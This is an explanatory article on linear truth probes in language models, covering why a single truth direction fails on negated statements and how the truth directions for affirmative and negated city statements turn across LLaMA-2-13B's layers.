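# Why a single truth direction fails on negated statements, and how the failure changes across a language model's layers

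## Probes, layers and negated sentences

A language model turns a sentence into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step to predict the next word. True and false statements tend to produce different activations. For simple factual sentences, researchers can find a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of activations along which true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other. They find it with a linear probe, a small classifier that scores an activation by how far it extends along one learned direction. Much of the interest comes from lie detection, since a working probe could flag a false output even when nothing in the model's text shows that it is false.

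A probe can be almost perfect on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and still fail when the sentence contains "not", as Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann first showed. Its scores on negated sentences are sometimes uninformative and sometimes reversed, with false sentences scoring higher than true ones. Telling these cases apart and finding where in the network each occurs requires understanding how the models and measurements work.

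### The residual stream

The models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that works on every token separately. Neither component replaces the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on, so that for a given token at layer $\ell$

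$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{update}_\ell$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an update stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. A trace of "Paris goes with France" can therefore remain alongside a later result that accounts for the "not", and a probe may pick up either.

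The residual stream's additive form does not guarantee that concepts lie along straight lines. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, argues in detail that each update depends non-linearly on the stream, so linear methods have to be justified by their results.

### Which token to read

A language model produces one vector per token at every layer. Most studies read only the vector at the final token, which in their datasets is usually a full stop. The main reason is that attention in these models lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the final token can draw on the whole sentence. At the word "Paris" in "The city of Paris is not in France.", the model has not yet processed "not" or "France", so the vector there cannot reflect whether the statement is true.

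Evidence that the information does reach the full stop, and not only that it can, comes from a patching experiment on Meta's LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The prompt contained two solved examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark stored the activations from a second version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they reran the false version, overwrote one vector at a time with its counterpart from the true version, and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, overwriting had a strong effect in three places: the city name, the 
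statement's last word and full stop, and the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They thought the second of these probably held a truth value for the whole sentence. They preferred the full stop to the last word because activations at the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself. For example, statements that end in "China" cluster together whether true or false.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) had seen the same thing with positive and negative sentiment. They named it the summarization motif, meaning that information about a clause gathers on the punctuation that closes it. When they removed the sentiment direction from a model's activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews. When they removed it only at the commas, the model lost 36%.

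The case for probing at the full stop varies with the model and the subject matter. Marks and Tegmark found the pattern in LLaMA-2-70B for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer questions about short passages and then set the activations of chosen tokens to zero. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's twenty-four, and none of Gemma's, although they were sufficient in three Gemma layers. Reasoning over a passage is a different task from judging one sentence, so the result applies only loosely here. Still, a probe that finds nothing at the full stop may have missed information stored at other tokens.

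### Training a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum, $w \cdot h$, is the score, and the weight vector $w$ is the candidate truth direction. There are two common ways to find $w$.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability that the statement is true, $\sigma(w \cdot h)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ until the probabilities fit the true and false labels as closely as possible. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) first subtract the average activation, so that the direction passes through the centre of the data, then train on 70% of the statements and test on the rest.

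Mass-mean probing needs no optimiser. Marks and Tegmark average the activations of all true statements, average those of all false statements, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the activations also vary with some unrelated feature whose direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts $w$ to cancel the interference, which helps classification but makes $w$ a worse estimate of the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that under idealised conditions (both classes normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$), logistic regression gives $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ rather than $\theta$.

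The difference between the mass-mean and logistic directions matters more in some cases than in others. For sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found the two directions nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 99.1%. Marks and Tegmark tested how well each direction changes a model's behaviour. They added a direction learned from city statements to the activations of false Spanish translations and checked whether the model now labelled them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as confident as it is for statements that are actually true. In LLaMA-2-13B the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic one 0.13, while in LLaMA-2-70B they scored 0.58 and 0.55. A probe can therefore classify well without finding the direction that the model's later layers use.

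### AUROC, and two ways to fail

Studies of negation mostly report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. With two true and two false statements there are four true–false pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true statement has the higher score. The scores here are invented:

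| Statement | Label | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | false | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The city of Tokyo is in France. | false | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **AUROC** | | **1** | **0.5** | **0** |

Probe A ranks all four pairs correctly. Probe B ranks two correctly and two incorrectly, so it is at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Probe C ranks every pair incorrectly, which takes as much information as ranking every pair correctly. Reversing the sign of its scores makes it perfect, whereas doing the same to probe B leaves its AUROC at 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 is an inversion, meaning that the probe separates true from false with the labels swapped.

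*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 for four kinds of probe trained on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On the trained model, all four reached 1.0, so the probes alone did not produce the separation between true and false statements.

The same paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation and anything else as failure, so it puts probe B and probe C in the same category. Averaging can also hide the difference, since a probe with an AUROC of 1 on half the topics and 0 on the other half has a mean of 0.5.

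AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on the classifier's cut-off between "true" and "false". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports a classifier that mislabelled about 200 city statements, all of them false, although its truth direction separated the dataset with an AUROC of 1.0. The classifier had learned its cut-off from other topics, and it was in the wrong place for this dataset. A misplaced cut-off could also explain low accuracy on negated statements, but an AUROC near 0 rules that out.

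### The same fact in four forms

Bürger and colleagues use the term polarity for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The standard datasets for testing it are *cities* and *neg_cities*, by Marks and Tegmark. For *cities*, they took cities of more than 500,000 people, leaving out city-states and names that occur twice, and wrote one true and one false statement about each using the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a statement's truth can't be guessed from a country name like "China" alone. For *neg_cities*, they inserted "not" into the same sentences. The versions in use have about 1,500 statements each.

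Every fact can then appear in four forms:

| Statement | Polarity | Un-negated claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | affirmative | true | true |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | affirmative | false | false |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | negated | true | false |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | negated | false | true |

Removing "not" from a negated statement gives the un-negated claim. Inserting "not" flips the label but leaves every other word in place, including the last word and the full stop where the probe reads. Each dataset is half true and half false, so the word "not" alone doesn't indicate the label either.

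Comparing a probe's scores on *cities* and *neg_cities* is a good test of what it has learned. Within *cities*, the truth of the statement is the same as the truth of the un-negated claim, so no amount of affirmative data can separate them. A probe that responds to a close association between "Paris" and "France", or to how predictable the text is, will score near 1 on *cities* and near 0 on *neg_cities*. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement, and found 0.85 on *cities* and −0.63 on *neg_cities*. The model still rates France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

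The table also shows why the network must do some computation to handle negation. If a true un-negated claim counts as +1 and a false one as −1, and an affirmative statement counts as +1 and a negated one as −1, the label is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe can only form weighted sums. In any weighted sum of these two numbers, the scores of the two true rows add up to the same total as the scores of the two false rows, so the true rows cannot both score higher than both false rows. One direction can separate true from false statements of both polarities only at layers where the model has already combined the claim with the "not". Bürger and colleagues describe the activations with a general truth direction, t_G, that works for both polarities, and a polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, that reverses on negated statements. They also extended the paired design to five more topics,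 including chemical symbols, animal classes and the home countries of inventors.

### Choosing a layer

A model with 32 layers offers 32 places to train a probe, and until recently most studies of truth directions picked one. Marks and Tegmark let their patching experiment decide, which pointed to layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues compared the distance between the true and the false activations with the spread inside each group. As Poulis and colleagues write it, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance at a layer is

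$$R = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(h_{\text{true}}) + \text{Var}(h_{\text{false}})}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all activations, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the means of the two classes, and the denominator adds up the variance within them. The layer with the highest $R$ wins. For Bürger and colleagues this was layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B, 13 in Mistral-7B, 14 in LLaMA2-13B, 16 in Gemma-7B and roughly 20 in Gemma-2-27B.

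The rule does not always give a clear result. In Llama-2-7B, Bao and colleagues found a peak for Spanish translations but hardly any separation on their other topics. Poulis and colleagues computed the ratio for nine tasks, from city locations to arithmetic with three operations, and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks.

Negation also complicates the choice of layer. A high $R$ on *cities* alone means that true and false statements lie far apart, which can happen in a layer that encodes truth or in one that encodes only the un-negated claim. If the researcher pools affirmative and negated statements, any component that reverses between them cancels out of the class means and adds to the spread within each class. This can move the peak in $R$, so the chosen layer depends partly on the statements used to compute $R$.

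A result from one layer may also not hold at others. A probe that fails on *neg_cities* at layer 12 might succeed at layer 16. This complicates comparisons between models. Bao and colleagues probe Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and Llama-3.1-70B at layer 33. If the larger model does better, the cause may be its size, or just that layer 33 falls later in its processing of "not". Probes at every layer are needed to show at what depth a single direction begins to work for both affirmative and negated statements, and whether larger models reach that point at a smaller relative depth (the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers).

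## The first test on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reported that a small classifier could tell true sentences from false ones using only a language model's activations, even on topics absent from the classifier's training data. That data contained very few negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for a larger model and tested it on sentences with "not", where it mostly did worse than guessing.

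### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made true and false sentences from tables. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with the value from another row ("34") makes it false. For the scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and then the opposite of each. In the examples they print, ChatGPT made the opposite by changing a content word, such as "cloudy" to "clear", rather than by adding "not".

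The classifier is not a linear probe. It is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and its output is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. They repeated this for every topic at five layers of two Meta models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, which have 32 layers each. These are the average accuracies over the six topics, where guessing gives 0.5:

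| Layer | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 32 (last) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

OPT-6.7b scored only 0.54 when shown a few labelled examples and asked directly. To check for overfitting, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels and retrained the classifier. It then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so the original classifier was not simply memorising sentences.

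They also printed the classifier's scores for a few extra sentences, two of them negated. "Humans don't need water" scored 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" scored 0.08. Both sentences are false, so the low scores are correct. But a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done just as well on these two, and only true negated sentences could have revealed that flaw.

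### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, and added a seventh dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals. They trained classifiers at layers 52, 56 and 60 because they thought a model would probably compute whether a sentence is true only after processing its grammar and meaning. They read the activation at the last word; the full stop had made little difference in early trials. For each dataset and layer they kept the best of ten classifiers, which somewhat inflates their figures, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had averaged three. On affirmative sentences from unseen topics, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, and reached 0.97 on capitals, which overlaps heavily with the cities dataset.

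They then negated some of the scientific facts and some of the company statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the sentences in each new set, NegFacts and NegCompanies, are true.

They tested the classifier on these sets after two kinds of training. Affirmative training used only affirmative statements and left out the test topic. Mixed training used all seven affirmative datasets, including the original versions of the test sentences, plus the negated set from the other topic.

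| Test set | Training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | affirmative | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| NegFacts | affirmative | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| NegFacts | mixed | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | affirmative | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| NegCompanies | affirmative | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| NegCompanies | mixed | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

After training on affirmative statements, accuracy on NegFacts is well below chance at all three layers. The result on NegCompanies is weaker. With 550 sentences in that set, random variation alone moves accuracy by about 0.02 in either direction. Accuracy is clearly below chance at layer 52 (0.431), only marginally below it at layer 56 (0.460), and slightly above it at the last layer.

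These are accuracies, not AUROCs, so a misplaced cut-off could account for some of the errors. But when half the sentences are true and the scores rank them well, a bad cut-off can lower accuracy only to 0.5, the accuracy of giving every sentence the same label. Accuracy falls below 0.5 only when a larger share of the false sentences than of the true ones scores above the cut-off. At least part of the ranking on NegFacts must therefore be reversed.

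The inversion is only partial. A classifier that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated fact exactly when it was right about the original, and would score about 0.18 on NegFacts. One that called every negated sentence false would score 0.5. The actual accuracies, 0.37 to 0.41, lie between the two, and there are at least two possible explanations that we can't distinguish from accuracies alone. The classifier may ignore "not" in only some sentences, or "not" may lower all the scores and hide part of the inversion.

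Mixed training raised every accuracy figure above chance, but accuracy on negated sentences was still 14 to 30 percentage points lower than on the affirmative ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found this surprisingly poor, though the proportions of the training data make it less surprising. For the NegFacts test, the classifier trained on 550 negated sentences and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so it could fit its data well while nearly ignoring negation. Including the original versions of the test sentences in training may even have lowered accuracy, because a classifier that has learned to score "The earth orbits the sun" highly may do the same for "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

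### Truth, or something that goes with it

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere, rather than a representation of truth itself. They compare this to an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognize the background instead of the animal, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

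They think truth probes are especially exposed to this problem. Training a probe requires sentences that people can label with certainty and that the model is likely to have learned about. This excludes most disputed or ambiguous claims, and many properties nearly coincide with truth in the sentences that remain. They list "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online", among others. More varied training data would rule out some of these properties but not all.

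The negation test is evidence about only some of the items on that list. Hardly anybody believes that the earth doesn't orbit the sun, so a classifier that tracked common belief would have labelled that sentence correctly. The actual classifier's failure on NegFacts therefore counts against common belief as much as against truth. A feature tied to the affirmative form, such as the truth of the un-negated claim, fits the result better. Negation can't show whether a probe that handled "not" correctly would be tracking truth or common belief.

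Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that would apply even to a perfect probe. Drawing on Jacqueline Harding's work on representation, they argue that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. High accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

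If labelled training data causes the failure, one remedy is to train without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a method for this, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Because the method uses negation, one might have expected it to work on negated statements.

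CCS starts from contrast pairs, which are two texts that say opposite things, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". A probe gives each text a number between 0 and 1. Write $p^+$ for the affirmative text and $p^-$ for the negated one. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalises a pair unless one of its numbers is close to 0. The total loss is zero only when one text gets 1 and the other gets 0. The loss doesn't determine whether 1 means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can never score below 50%.

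Across ten datasets and five models, Burns and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, reached 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. On GPT-J, the only model in their study with the same decoder-only design as LLaMA, CCS scored 61.7%. Most of their pairs consisted of a question followed by opposite answers, such as "Yes" and "No" or "Positive" and "Negative", so success on them doesn't require a model to process a "not" in the middle of a sentence.

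Levinstein and Herrmann paired the scientific facts and company statements with their negations. Their CCS probes were trained to minimize loss and reached a very low one, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

### Why the loss does not pick out truth

A small example shows how both can happen. It pairs each of four affirmative sentences with its negation. The table gives $p^+$ and $p^-$ for three imaginary probes. The first tracks truth, the second detects the absence of "not", and the third outputs 1 for affirmative sentences about Paris and for negated sentences about Tokyo.

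| Affirmative sentence | Truth | No "not" | Paris or Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Paris is in Japan. | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Tokyo is in Japan. | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Tokyo is in France. | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Loss** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| **Accuracy** | **100%** | **50%** | **50%** |

All three have a perfect loss. Burns and colleagues had foreseen the "no 'not'" solution and tried to block it by normalising the activations. They split the activations into affirmative and negated groups and subtracted each group's average from its members, so both groups average zero. A linear probe scores a normalised activation $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$, so its average score is $b$ for both groups. The probe therefore can't score every affirmative sentence high and every negated one low.

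A neural network can still separate the groups, because two clouds of points with the same centre may have different shapes. When Levinstein and Herrmann used a network with one hidden layer as the CCS probe, it learned to detect negation at layers 56 and 60. Its average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones at layer 56, and 0.968 and 0.035 at layer 60. At layer 52 the averages were 0.389 and 0.601, so the network had reached a low loss in some other way, and its accuracy was 50.2%.

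Linear probes also failed, but for a different reason. They found directions that gave a low loss but had nothing to do with truth, much like the "Paris or Tokyo" column. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter online version of the paper, reports accuracies of 53% to 56% for these probes, at losses of 0.002 to 0.004. In the notes to the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) credit Daniel Filan with pointing out that the probes could not tell affirmative from negated sentences after normalisation.

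Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the question gives such a solution. If $h$ is 1 for any chosen set of questions and 0 for the rest, a probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has zero loss, because its two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them.

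Their experiments with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, show that training can find them. They took film reviews, formed contrast pairs by labelling each review both positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the added word perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

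### What remained open

The random-word experiment also shows why a probe's failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the information being probed for. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in Chinchilla's activations, the reviews still separated by sentiment, though less prominently than by the added word. The activations therefore contained information about sentiment, even though CCS had found a different feature.

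Similarly, Levinstein and Herrmann's results show that the classifier they rebuilt does not track truth for both affirmative and negated statements at the three layers they tried, but LLaMA-30b could still have a direction that does. Affirmative training data can't separate a statement's truth from the truth of its un-negated claim, so a classifier could learn to track the latter even in a layer where a direction for truth was available.

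The choice of layers also matters, because all three lie in the last seventh of the network, while Azaria and Mitchell's accuracies had peaked halfway through LLaMA-2-7B and a little later in OPT-6.7b. The classifier is a neural network and could in principle combine the claim with the "not" by itself, so even a success would not have shown that the model had already done so along one direction. The failure might also have come from LLaMA-30b handling negation badly.

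A reader's comment under the online post *How well do truth probes generalise*, however, reports that truth probes often generalise well to negated datasets in LLaMA-2-70B, even where true sentences are less probable than false ones. For negated Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and the model's log probability was −0.89, so those probes could not have been relying on how likely the text was. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues started from Levinstein and Herrmann's result and explained it with the two truth directions, t_G and t_P.

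## How the directions for statements and their negations turn across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their classifiers only in the last layers of LLaMA-30b, so their results don't show how a network handles "not" in earlier layers. Marks and Tegmark studied early and middle layers, and examined how *cities* and *neg_cities* each separate before testing whether a probe trained on one works on the other. In LLaMA-2-13B, the true and false statements in each dataset separate along a clear direction. The two directions are opposite in an early layer, perpendicular about five layers later, and aligned a few layers after that.

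### From 5,120 numbers to a plot

The residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 numbers per token. Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the activations in two dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are called principal components, and the first two are the axes of the plot.

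PCA doesn't use the truth labels, which researchers use only afterwards to colour the points. This is an advantage here because each activation has 5,120 numbers and *cities* has only 1,496 statements, so a linear classifier can nearly always fit its training labels, even random ones. If true and false statements form separate clouds in a PCA plot, the difference between them must be among the largest differences in the data.

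Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's average before running PCA on both datasets together. They explain in their online data explorer that the two datasets would otherwise sit in different parts of the plot. The subtraction removes the average effect of the word "not" and keeps the differences among statements of the same polarity. For each dataset, one can then draw an arrow from the centre of the false statements to the centre of the true ones. The angle between the two arrows changes from layer to layer.

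### Opposed, perpendicular and aligned

The 2024 revision of *The Geometry of Truth* shows the truth directions for statements and for their negations in LLaMA-2-13B at layers 6, 11 and 15. At layer 6 the two directions are opposite, so the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" lies on the same side as the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France". At layer 11 the directions are perpendicular, and a separate plot shows them still perpendicular at layer 12. At layer 15 they are the same, so true statements lie on one side whether or not they are negated. The model has 40 layers, so the whole change occurs between relative depths of 0.15 and 0.38.

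The first version of the paper, from 2023, concentrated on the original LLaMA-13B, an older model of the same size. The same sequence begins there, but it starts a little later and the plots don't reach alignment:

| Model | No clear separation | Opposed | Perpendicular | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | layer 6 | layer 8 | layers 10, 12 and 13 | not shown |
| LLaMA-2-13B | not shown | layer 6 | layers 11 and 12 | layer 15 |

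In LLaMA-13B, the mismatch between Spanish translations and their negations also develops over the layers, so it isn't peculiar to cities and countries.

Changing "larger" to "smaller" can also produce a reversal, as adding "not" does. Marks and Tegmark built two datasets of number comparisons, with statements such as "Fifty-three is larger than fifty-one" in one and "Fifty-three is smaller than fifty-one" in the other. In LLaMA-13B, the directions for these two datasets are still nearly opposite at layer 13, where those for *cities* and *neg_cities* are already perpendicular.

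### A feature that ignores "not"

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, such as that between "Paris" and "France", whether or not the sentence contains "not". A feature that responds to this association is high for true statements in *cities* and for false statements in *neg_cities*. In the data explorer, they offer the relation "is in the country of" as a candidate for this feature. They suggest that later layers then compute a more abstract feature, which correlates with truth in both datasets and becomes more prominent than the early one. They call the general explanation "misalignment from correlational inconsistency".

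The three pictures follow from this account if the two features have perpendicular directions. With truth on the horizontal axis (true statements to the right) and association on the vertical axis (closely associated pairs at the top), going from false to true in *cities* means moving right and up. In *neg_cities* it means moving right and down, because the true statements there name pairs that are not closely associated. The distance moved along each axis depends on how strongly the layer represents that feature.

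| Stronger feature | Arrow for *cities* | Arrow for *neg_cities* | Picture | AUROC on *neg_cities* of a probe trained on *cities* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| association | up | down | opposed | near 0 |
| neither | right and up | right and down | perpendicular | about 0.5 |
| truth | right | right | aligned | near 1 |

The last column gives the predicted result for a mass-mean probe, which scores statements along the *cities* arrow. When the arrows are perpendicular, true and false statements in *neg_cities* get the same average score, because the probe's association part lowers the score of true statements by as much as its truth part raises it. Inversion and chance performance can therefore come from the same two features in different proportions. In LLaMA-13B at layer 13, probes trained on *cities* generalised poorly to *neg_cities*, which agrees with the middle row.

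The arrows can turn even if both features keep the same direction. They are about 127 degrees apart when association is twice as strong as truth and about 53 degrees apart when truth is twice as strong as association, so a gradual shift in the proportions turns them gradually.

In a plot of *cities* alone, truth and association appear as one axis. When *neg_cities* is added, half of the true statements have a close association and half don't, so PCA can separate the two features.

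Marks and Tegmark considered two other explanations in the 2023 version. The model may have no truth direction, only features such as association or the sizes of numbers, each of which correlates with truth in some dataset. Or it may represent the truth of affirmative statements, negated statements and comparisons as separate features.

The perpendicular stage fits separate truth features for affirmative and negated statements at least as well as it fits Marks and Tegmark's association account. Two unrelated directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. On the association account, the directions in LLaMA-13B stay perpendicular from layer 10 to layer 13 only if the two features remain about equally strong throughout. The other stages fit the association account better. Separate truth features do not explain why the directions are opposite at layer 6 of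 LLaMA-2-13B or why they agree at layer 15. An association feature alone explains layer 6 but not layer 15, because it cannot place the true statements of both datasets on the same side.

The order of the stages also makes sense if combining two pieces of information takes extra layers. A model has to identify which city goes with which country before it can apply "both" or "not" to the result. In LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw true and false conjunctions, such as "It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Tokyo is in Japan", separate about four layers later than simple city statements. Poulis and colleagues later measured a similar change of dominance from layer to layer in another model.

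### Plausible text as a rival explanation

Language models are trained to predict text, and representing how plausible a sentence is would clearly help with that. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlates with log probability in LLaMA-2-70B, even more strongly for Spanish translations than for cities. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together exactly, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

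| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and English translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Plausibility therefore correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones, as the feature behind the opposed stage must. The association that Marks and Tegmark describe might be no more than the likelihood the model assigns to the text. The two are hard to separate because the association between Paris and France is one reason "France" is a likely next word.

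Marks and Tegmark tested plausibility with a dataset called *likely*, which contains 10,000 pieces of text that aren't factual claims. They used LLaMA-13B to generate passages of up to 100 tokens, ending each with either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. A probe trained to tell these two classes apart learns a direction for predictable text without using any truth labels.

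The *likely* probe beat chance on some true/false datasets but generally did badly, especially on negated statements and on number comparisons, where probability and truth are almost uncorrelated. For example, LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", although only the latter is true. Probes trained on number comparisons still reached at least 92% accuracy on Spanish translations. They must have learned something besides plausibility, because plausibility would hardly have helped them in training.

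This is good evidence that plausibility is not a substitute for truth, but much weaker evidence that the early feature is not plausibility. A plausibility direction ought to fail on negated statements, so the *likely* probe's failure there is compatible with both interpretations. The dataset also measures how predictable the last token is in arbitrary text, whereas the early feature may concern only whether a particular city and country belong together.

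### Training on statements together with their negations

If a probe trained on *cities* learns a mixture of truth and association, adding *neg_cities* to its training data should remove the association. Suppose that truth points right, association points up, and both have strength 2. The arrow for *cities* then goes 2 right and 2 up, and the arrow for *neg_cities* goes 2 right and 2 down. Both datasets are the same size and half true, so mass-mean probing on the two together gives the average of the arrows, which goes 2 right because the vertical parts cancel.

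In LLaMA-13B, probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better to other datasets, as Marks and Tegmark had predicted. These probes should still be slightly less accurate on some affirmative datasets. Association is a useful clue to truth when no sentence contains "not", but probes trained on both polarities cannot rely on it.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) can also rule out association. A statement and its negation involve the same city and country, so a probe that tracks association gives both the same score, which the CCS loss penalises. Marks and Tegmark trained CCS on pairs from *cities* and *neg_cities*, among others, and its probes generalised, on average, only slightly worse than mass-mean probes. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes had performed barely above chance. Unlike Levinstein and Herrmann, Marks and Tegmark used a middle layer and very uniform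 sentences, which leave fewer unrelated features for CCS to find. Either difference could explain their better result.

Marks and Tegmark also used their intervention on Spanish translations to test directions learned from both affirmative and negated statements, because a direction can classify statements accurately without the model relying on it. In LLaMA-13B, they added each direction to the activations at the statement's last word and full stop in layers 7 to 13.

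They measured the effect through the probability difference, $PD = P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$. Let $PD^{+}$ be its average for true statements and $PD^{-}$ its average for false statements, both without any change to the activations, and let $PD^{-}_{*}$ be the average for false statements after the direction has been added. The normalised indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}}$$

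Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average is 0.8 for true statements and −0.7 for false ones, and that adding the direction raises the false average to 0.5. That average has moved 1.2 of the 1.5 units between the two, so the effect is 0.8. To turn true statements into false ones, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the direction and measured how far the true average moved toward the false one. An effect above 1 means the model became more confident in the wrong label than it normally is when that label is correct.

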